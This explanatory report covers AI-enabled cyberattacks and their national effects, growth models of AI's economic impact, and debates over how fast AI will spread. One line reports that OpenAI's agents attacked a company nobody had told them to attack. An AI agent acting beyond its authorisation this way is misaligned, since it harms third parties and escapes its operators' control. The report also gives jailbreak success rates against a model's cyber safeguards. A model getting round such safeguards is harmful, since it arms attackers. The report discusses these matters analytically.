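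AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting their strongest models. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). OpenAI began releasing Astra, with safeguards, less than a month later. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten against Astra would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). However, OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts suspicious ones.

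Any head start ends when anyone can download an equally capable model. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimate that downloadable models trail the best restricted ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. With that lag, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026 and would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate may not apply to the most recent jumps in capability, so the head start could be longer. In four to seven months, a well-run company can repair its most exposed systems but can't replace old equipment that nobody can update.

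For now the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more than defenders, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

### Has anything changed at the national level?

So far, the known attacks have done limited damage. The attack on the European Commission disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days (Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026)), but staff still received their pay. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down, but pension and welfare payments continued. In both cases officials switched systems off as a precaution, so defenders caused some of the disruption.

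National counts of cyber incidents show no clear effect from AI before the autumn of 2026. The NCSC dealt with 337 incidents in the year to August, of which 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The previous year's figures were 429 and 204. Unless the NCSC changed its definitions, serious incidents fell while AI's measured cyber skills were rising fast. In November, however, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined (ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Publicity may have prompted some of those reports.

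A large enough cyberattack can measurably reduce a country's output. An attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the company's production in September 2025, and Britain's Office for National Statistics estimated that the fall in car manufacturing took 0.17 percentage points off GDP growth that month. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in that attack, or measured a comparable national loss from one that did involve AI.

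A cyberattack can do great damage without giving the attacker a strategic advantage. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine around the world and cost companies about $10 billion by the US government's estimate. It did not make Ukraine give in to Russia. An hour before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which Ukraine's forces relied on, but Russia still failed to take Kyiv.

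Many scholars think such failures are typical. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke argues that victims can usually repair the damage, so an attacker gains little unless it follows up with physical force. Kostyuk and Zhukov tested this in *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), using records of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016, and found that the cyberattacks had no discernible effect on the fighting. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer attributes such failures to a trade-off between an operation's speed, the damage it does and the attacker's control over it, where improving one usually makes the others worse. NotPetya, for example, did enormous damage partly because it spread far beyond Ukraine, even to Russian companies.

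The main objection to these studies is that they measure the wrong kind of effect. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that states use cyber operations to gain an advantage gradually without going to war, for example by stealing technology year after year. Such gains are hard to measure, and stolen designs are less useful to a country without the experience to build from them. But a study that looks for changes on the battlefield would miss these gains.

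All these works predate the models of 2026. AI could weaken Maschmeyer's argument in particular, because much of the trade-off he describes comes from the time skilled people need to study a target and prepare an operation, and AI could greatly reduce that time. Control may be harder to improve, since OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Gartzke's argument depends less on the attacker's skill. A state that could shut down an enemy's power grid in an afternoon would still need a way to exploit the outage before power returned hours or days later.

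## What growth models say about fast economic change

Earlier technologies took over particular kinds of work, and people kept doing the rest. If AI could do most work, history would be a weaker guide, so economists use growth models to estimate what might happen. Published estimates for the next decade range from an unnoticeable gain to an economy that doubles every few years. Most of the difference comes from a few assumptions about how much work AI will do and what will stay scarce.

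### Multiplying tasks by savings

The simplest estimate needs two numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

If AI affects tasks that make up 10% of the economy's costs and makes them 20% cheaper, total costs fall by 2%, and the same workers and machines can produce about 2% more.

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a figure ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* gives the inputs for both estimates.

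| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| **Share of tasks affected** | **4.6%** | **30%** |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| **Average cost saving** | **14.4%** | **22.8%** |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

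Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Aghion and Bunel count 6.5 times as many tasks as Acemoglu and assume a saving 1.6 times as large, so they disagree with him more about how much work AI will do than about how much it will save. Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision, where firms often have to build a system for each use. General-purpose chatbots need less custom building, so his figure may be too low.

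Acemoglu estimates a productivity gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year, too small to detect in national statistics. Aghion and Bunel estimate nearly 0.7 points, close to half the rate at which American output per hour grew between 2007 and 2019.

Both calculations count the tasks that firms will find worth automating within about ten years. This assumes a translation lag, so neither calculation can be used to estimate how long the effects of AI will take. The formula also leaves out new products, faster research and extra investment that AI attracts, and it becomes less accurate as the savings get larger.

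### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is one that stays slow or scarce and so limits total output, however much the other tasks improve. How tightly it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to other tasks, firms use about σ% more of it relative to those tasks. If σ is below 1, firms spend a smaller share of their money on a task as it gets cheaper.

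The usual model combines tasks by raising the amount of each one to the power (σ − 1)/σ, adding up the weighted results, and raising the total to the power σ/(σ − 1). When σ is below 1 the first power is negative, so the term for a task shrinks to zero as the amount of that task becomes unlimited. If such tasks made up a share *s* of output, the remaining terms add up to 1 − *s* of the old total, and output changes by the factor

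(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0.5, this reduces to 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. By the same arithmetic, if coding became instant, a team whose projects are 30% coding could finish at most 43% more projects.

The formula assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the workers and machines that used to do the unlimited tasks all move to the remaining ones, the power becomes 1/(σ − 1) and the gain is larger.

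| Share of output that becomes unlimited | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.25) | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.5) | Same, if workers and machines move (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 100 | 10,000 |

As *s* approaches 1, the factor grows without limit, but most of the gain comes at the very end. If σ is 0.5 and no workers move, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by ten. This is why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains only after AI has taken over the vast majority of bottlenecks.

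σ is uncertain, with estimates ranging from below 1 to above 1. If it is above 1, there are no bottlenecks in this sense, because enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a bottleneck model to American data since 1950. It finds that machines have improved at least five percentage points a year faster than workers, so the main benefit of automating a task is that productivity at that task then grows faster. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, total factor productivity would have barely grown since then. In the paper's simulation, growth speeds up for at least 75 years and eventually passes 5% a year. Yet output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060.

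Jones and Tonetti call the draft behind these figures very preliminary, and they estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT. The slow start results partly from fitting the model to past automation, so the acceleration would come sooner if AI automates tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, but not how quickly it gets there. In Epoch AI's growth model, where σ is about 0.6, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. The bottleneck formula gives a similar result. If tasks worth 30% of output became unlimited, output would rise by a factor of about 1.7. If that took three years, growth would average 20% a year. Growth would then fall back unless AI kept taking over more tasks.

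### The case for explosive growth

Extra machines normally bring smaller and smaller gains because the number of people available to work with them is limited, and the population does not grow faster as the economy gets richer. AI that could fully replace workers would remove this limit. An economy could spend part of its output on more AI workers, and the extra output they produced would pay for still more.

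Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out when this loop would produce explosive growth, which they define as world output rising at least 30% above its previous record in a year. In their simplest model, technology never improves and AI workers are only as productive as the average American. Growth still passes 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

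They estimate that about $15,000 of 2023 hardware could do as much computing as a human brain. At that price, the economy has to save about 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for a Western country. Matching the American labour force of 165 million would cost about $2.5 trillion, less than half of what the United States would invest in a year at that savings rate.

In this model, growth falls by about 40% when the cost of an AI worker doubles, so growth would be about 18% a year at $30,000 per worker. Adding a $100,000 industrial robot to every AI worker would reduce growth to about 7%. The calculation also assumes that chips hardly wear out. If 30% of the stock needed replacing each year, the economy would have to save about 40% of its output, as a few East Asian countries have done. Chip prices would also rise if everyone tried to buy at once.

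Improving technology makes explosive growth easier. Let β be the percentage rise in output from 1% more capital, including AI workers, and let *r* be the percentage by which 1% more research spending eventually raises the level of technology. Growth keeps accelerating if

β + r > 1

Because new ideas get harder to find, *r* is only about 0.32 for the economy as a whole, so β has to exceed 0.68. If doubling the number of factories and AI workers doubled output, β would be about 1.

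Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and complain that most critics never calculate how much growth their objection would still allow. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. But every version of their argument assumes AI that can replace people at nearly all tasks, including physical work. They argue for what would follow from such AI, but offer weak evidence about when it will exist.

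The economist Matt Clancy, quoted by the think tank AEI, doubts that growth models work at rates this far outside experience. A decade of 20% growth would produce about 90 years' worth of normal progress. A simplification that hardly matters at 2% growth, such as ignoring how long it takes to get planning permission, could matter a great deal at 20%.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) applies the same loop to physical work. It assumes that AI already does all mental work cheaply. AI would first direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace those workers and build more robots. Forethought estimates that, with today's physical technology, the number of robots could at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

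It reaches this figure in two ways. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it uses. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If the robot works around the clock and twice as well as an average labourer on $40,000 a year, it does work worth $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of building new factories quickly raises the payback time to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

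Both methods leave things out. Robots also need mines, power stations and roads. Dividing the whole American capital stock by annual GDP gives almost three years instead of two, and that assumes all output goes into new capital. The second method values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful.

Forethought describes the post as a rough research note, and near the end it gives the doubling time as "a few years". That longer figure seems more reasonable for a whole industrial system, although output of a single product could grow faster, as shipbuilding did in wartime. Forethought expects doublings to speed up as robots get cheaper, eventually taking only days or weeks. The main evidence is that fruit flies and rats can multiply that fast, which shows that such speed is physically possible but not that anyone could build machines that match it.

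### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and two of its five authors are Anthropic economists, according to Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in people thinking AI will matter. However, the paper includes a scenario in which AI hardly matters, publishes its equations and gives no probabilities.

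The model divides work into cognitive jobs, which employ 62% of workers, and all other jobs, which AI does not affect directly. Every scenario starts in mid-2026 with AI able to affect 14% of the economy's tasks and people using it for 10% of those, or 1.4% of all tasks.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
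| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

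The scenarios differ mainly in what AI can do, how widely people use it, and how much it helps. The model multiplies these three inputs together. Each is 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, so their combined effect is 20 times as large.

Extra capital also raises GDP. In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity rises by 3.1%, about what the task formula gives, but GDP rises by 8.3%. Most of the difference comes from firms buying machines to do the automated work, which makes the capital stock 14% larger.

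The 15% growth rate is for a single year near the steepest part of the adoption curve. In the last year of the paper's extreme scenario, the share of all tasks done with AI rises from about 17% to 30%. Growth that depends on moving cognitive work to machines has to slow once most of that work has moved, unless robots take over physical work too. The model stops in 2030, largely because it leaves out advances in robotics.

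Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside economists who commented on a draft saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understates what the data already show.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth, and they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving very fast. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5% is more reasonable. Even that would double incomes in about 15 years, while growth of 16.6% would multiply them by ten in the same time. They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They think double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold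 at once.

AI must first automate work quickly across the whole economy. In the extreme scenario, the share of tasks done with AI doubles about every nine and a half months for three and a half years. AI use would take about six years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with nearly nine in the substantial scenario and 19 in the modest one. The Census Bureau's figures for American firms imply about 12 years. This makes the extreme scenario look unlikely by 2030 but doesn't rule it out, because the figures count firms rather than tasks, and use within firms is growing faster than the number of firms using AI.

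Fast growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. GDP growth is roughly the average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of spending. If automated sectors grew by 50% a year and the rest of the economy by 2%, the automated sectors would need about 17% of all spending to bring total growth to 10%. With σ below 1, the automated sectors' share of spending shrinks as their products get cheaper. Information technology has improved enormously since 1985 but still accounts for less than 5% of American output. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards messy jobs, services where customers want a human, and scarce physical inputs. Conversable Economist (2026) likewise points out that AI cannot create more land or natural resources.

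The bottleneck argument is probably the strongest objection to growth that stays explosive, but it is weaker against a decade of very fast growth. If bottlenecks made up only 10% of today's output, the formula with σ at 0.5 would still allow output to rise tenfold. If that took 15 years, growth would average 16.6% a year. The dispute therefore depends on how much work remains a bottleneck, and nobody has measured that for future AI.

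The third assumption is that someone buys the extra output and firms invest enough to produce it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models a spiral in which firms replace workers, the workers spend less, and other firms cut costs by replacing more workers. The top fifth of American earners account for roughly half to two thirds of consumer spending, and many of them do the office work most exposed to AI. Chen presents the spiral as a stress test, not a forecast, and governments could respond by redistributing income. Anthropic's model omits weak demand, even though nearly all the extra income in its extreme scenario goes to owners of capital.

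Investment looks like a harder problem in the next few years. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Capital in the model is worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the extra capital would cost about two years of GDP, or roughly $19 trillion a year from mid-2026. That is more than 20 times current American spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost and foreign savers could pay part of it, but Korinek and colleagues simply assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the return on it. When they assume 1% instead, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%.

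Fourth, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. Jones warns that bottlenecks could make such attacks more harmful, because damage to one essential part of the economy, such as the financial system, can stop everything that depends on it. This assumption has held so far, because the attacks known to date have been far too small to break it. A loss of 1% of American GDP would be about $300 billion, or 30 times the worldwide cost of NotPetya. However, attackers have had the strongest models for only a few months.

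The last assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively. A few years of double-digit growth may not require this. Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model has no technological progress at all. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, faster research raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research spending rises only in line with GDP and the benefits of new ideas take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues call this effect a likely lower bound, because they leave out the possibility that better AI speeds up AI research. However, the large productivity gains they assume for each task may already depend on that speedup.

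Whether AI research can speed itself up depends on *r*, the return to research. If AI does all the research and its research output rises in proportion to the level of technology, progress accelerates without extra capital only when *r* is above 1. For the whole economy *r* is about a third, so research alone would not be enough. For computer chips, estimates that Forethought cites imply an *r* of about 5, although it notes that chips are a famous outlier. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time without the rest of the economy doing the same. We have little evidence so far that it has, since by September 2026 Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its own pace that it could attribute to AI.

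## Whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

Growth models take the speed of adoption as an input, so they can't predict how fast AI will spread. New technologies now reach most countries much sooner than they did in the nineteenth century. The Census Bureau's figures imply that AI will take roughly 8 to 16 years to spread from 10% to 90% of American firms. People disagree about whether AI will keep to that pace or spread much faster as it becomes more capable.

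### The slow view

The best-known statement of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They expect the economic effects to be large but to take decades, because the effects come from using AI rather than inventing it.

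The view that AI is a normal technology does not require AI progress to slow down. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that people should not adopt this view because OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed them, or drop it because of a breakthrough. Most of the limits the guide describes are in habits, workplaces and laws, so an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

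The essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to effect into four stages. In a talk of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan lists what slows each stage and how to measure it.

| Stage | What limits its speed | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | Capable models are not yet reliable | Trials with professional users |
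| Early adoption | Users need time to learn, and errors can do harm | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

AI adoption is most limited where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these tools rely on statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already spotted.

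The list of old methods is weaker evidence than the sepsis case, because agencies lose little by ignoring complex models if those models predict people's behaviour hardly any better than simple ones.

Products for high-stakes work also improve slowly because developers have to learn from real use. Self-driving cars took about two decades to develop, since safety limited how much driving each new version could do. The program AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human within hours.

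Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on generative AI concerns how much people use it. Many American adults were using it by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The essay puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. Use has grown since, so these figures serve only as a baseline.

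The case that AI will spread quickly rests on four premises: AI reaches users over networks they already have, it can help organisations adopt it, a capable enough system can take over a worker's role with little reorganisation, and organisations that delay lose ground to competitors. Evidence can support one of these premises without supporting the others.

### Instant access

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, argues that AI should be compared with social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years, rather than with electricity and personal computers, which it resembles less.

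People gained access to AI quickly, but use of its more advanced features lagged well behind. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, although it apparently had only about 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Doctors also changed their habits slowly. About 11% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and about 12% did in 2024.

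Access alone had led few people to use reasoning models, but use rose after a change in the product. GPT-5, released in August 2025, automatically switches to longer reasoning for some requests. Within days of the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of users using reasoning each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among paying ones. Developers can therefore raise use quickly when they can make the choice for users. However, more than nine in ten free users still did not use reasoning on a given day.

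The critique also objects that surveys of adults miss the heaviest users and the companies whose own software calls an AI model. The rapid growth in use among OpenAI's existing enterprise customers is some evidence for this. The critique is right that AI can be delivered quickly, but that does not mean customers will quickly change how they work.

### AI that helps to install itself

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) that AI with human abilities would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee, because it could read the firm's messages and documents in minutes and copy what other AI workers had learned. Newman's *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an analysis of the slow view, similarly suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to restructure the job.

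Peng estimates that software and databases made up about two thirds of the complementary investment for computers, so AI that did all the software work for free would cut that investment by about two thirds. The 11-day translation of Bun suggests that AI can already do some of this work when the task is well defined.

So far, however, AI companies have also used people to help customers adopt their products. OpenAI has engineers who work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses such as personalised pesticide advice.

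Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. AI has to learn it through use, separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm, and privacy concerns limit how much of what it learns from one customer can be used to help another. A system with access to a firm's meetings for a year might learn much of this, but that year would be part of the lag. AI also cannot make people agree to a change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

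### A replacement for a worker

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that a firm could take on like a colleague who works from home. Such a system might arrive before firms had finished integrating weaker ones, so its economic effect could be sudden.

Patel uses the same idea to explain why adoption has been slow. Firms routinely hire people without reorganizing around each one. He argues that if current models could do what people do, firms would already be using them far more, so slow adoption is a sign that the models still lack some of those abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute more of the slowness to conditions outside the models. If Patel is right, today's adoption figures are a poor guide to how fast a more capable system would spread.

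Evidence from software fits both explanations. At the company that set out to double its output, code review became the bottleneck. Reorganising could ease the bottleneck, but so could a model that rarely made mistakes. Suppose a task has 20 steps and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task without a mistake in 82% of attempts (0.99²⁰), and somebody has to find the 18% that contain mistakes. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time, and checking a sample may be enough.

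Some barriers would remain even for a system that never made mistakes. In radiology, for example, regulators and insurers would still have to accept software that works alone. The premise is therefore most plausible for unlicensed work that people already do remotely, such as customer support.

### Competition between firms and states

In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, a race between the United States and China pushes people to give AI more and more autonomy. Newman describes a commercial version, in which start-ups or lightly regulated countries adopt AI first and outcompete cautious rivals, much as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws.

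Uber entered New York in 2011 and overtook the city's yellow taxis in daily trips in 2017. Its drivers supplied the cars, and investors covered its heavy losses. A start-up trying to displace a bank or a hospital would need licences, capital and customers' trust, so it would probably take longer than six years.

New firms usually start too small to replace old ones quickly. In the United States, they employ roughly 2% of workers in their first year. Even if every new firm were built around AI, those founded over a decade would employ only about a fifth of workers, unless they grew much faster than start-ups usually do. Large established firms have also adopted AI more than small ones so far, which we would not expect if new firms were driving its spread. New firms could matter more if AI comes to require more reorganisation, because they have no old system to replace. For example, nearly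 all the North Carolina cotton mills that opened after 1919 used electricity.

Competition between states speeds adoption most when the threat is immediate, as it was when Ukraine adopted small drones. The case for faster spread is strongest for attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption.

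### Driverless taxis as a test

Driverless taxis come close to being drop-in replacements for human drivers, because the software takes over one well-defined job on existing roads and passengers already know how to order a ride by phone.

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Waymo began offering driverless rides to the general public near Phoenix in October 2020, and California allowed it to charge for them throughout San Francisco from August 2023. The company reports that paid rides grew from about 100,000 a week in August 2024 to more than 400,000 in February 2026, doubling about every nine months.

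The need to demonstrate safety explains much of the early delay in deploying driverless cars. If deaths occur at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is exp(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

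But a service covers the distance faster as it grows, and a fleet 20 times as large would take less than eight months. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver. That is too few miles to establish much about deaths, but serious injuries are more common. Waymo reports about 90% fewer crashes that cause serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

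In this industry, moving too fast could set a company back. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

Waymo was still small in early 2026. Lyft, the second-largest American ride-hailing company, provided about 16 million rides a week in 2024. Waymo's volume was about 2.5% of that, and probably less than 1% of the national total. Doubling every nine months implies a *b* of 0.92 on the logistic curve. If *b* stayed at that value and the ceiling were 100%, driverless taxis would take about three years to reach 10% of rides and nearly five more to reach 90%, around 2034. Each new city requires cars, depots and permission, so growth could easily slow.

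On this projection, the steep part of the curve would be almost as fast as hybrid corn's in Iowa, but the whole process would take 25 years. Most of the delay came before the technology was safe enough to sell, as the slow view predicts for high-stakes work, and passengers adopted it quickly after that.

### What economists and AI experts forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked whether people disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do or about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, so the results may not represent experts in general.

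Respondents forecast American GDP growth both unconditionally and under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people, but respondents had to judge for themselves how widely people would use AI. The table gives median forecasts of annual growth.

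| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher if it happened. Their most common explanation for such a small effect was slow and uneven adoption, with electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

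Economists forecast less growth than AI professionals, even though the two groups expect about the same amount of AI use. In the rapid scenario for 2050, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours, and the median AI professional expected 60%. The groups must therefore disagree about how much that use is worth, or about what else will hold growth back. Superforecasters expected AI to assist with only 33% of hours but forecast more growth than economists.

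People within each group disagreed more than the groups did with one another. Karger and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is mostly about economic effects, whereas the economist Tom Cunningham had argued that it was mostly about capabilities. According to a summary of the study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), only 5.2% of the variance lies between scenarios.

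A rough calculation for 2025–29 shows how the figure can be so small. The middle 80% of economists' combined growth forecast runs from 0.73% to 4.56%, which implies a variance of about 2.2 if the distribution is normal. Their medians imply growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario and about 2.4% otherwise. With a 14% chance of the rapid scenario, the variance between the two cases is 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.9², or about 0.1, which is just under 5% of the total. The share is small partly because economists thought the rapid scenario unlikely. Learning which scenario had come true would remove little of their uncertainty, but this does not show that capabilities hardly matter.

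In a survey of AI researchers, the median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69-year gap reflects how the wording of a question affects the answers, and cannot measure how long AI will take to spread. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, nevertheless interpret the later date as including economic deployment, which would imply a much longer lag.

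### Where the predictions differ

Narayanan and Kapoor say 2027 will be much like 2025, while *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research that year. The two sides also make different predictions about things that statisticians can measure over the next few years.

The share of working hours that involve AI is probably the most useful measure. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues estimated it at about 3% in 2024 and expected it to reach 10% by 2030, or 24% in the rapid scenario. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, the two increases would add about 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth. It would be strong evidence for the slow view if AI reached the abilities of the rapid scenario while the share stayed near 10%, and evidence against it if the share rose well above 24%.

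Aschenbrenner's argument implies that use will jump soon after a system can do a whole remote job, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to keep rising gradually. They expect adoption in high-stakes work to remain generally slow. That expectation would look wrong if, by 2030, hospitals routinely let software report abnormal scans without a radiologist.

The two sides disagree less about jobs than their titles suggest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. Faster progress at AI laboratories would be an early sign of that, but it would contradict their main claim only if other organisations also adopted AI faster.
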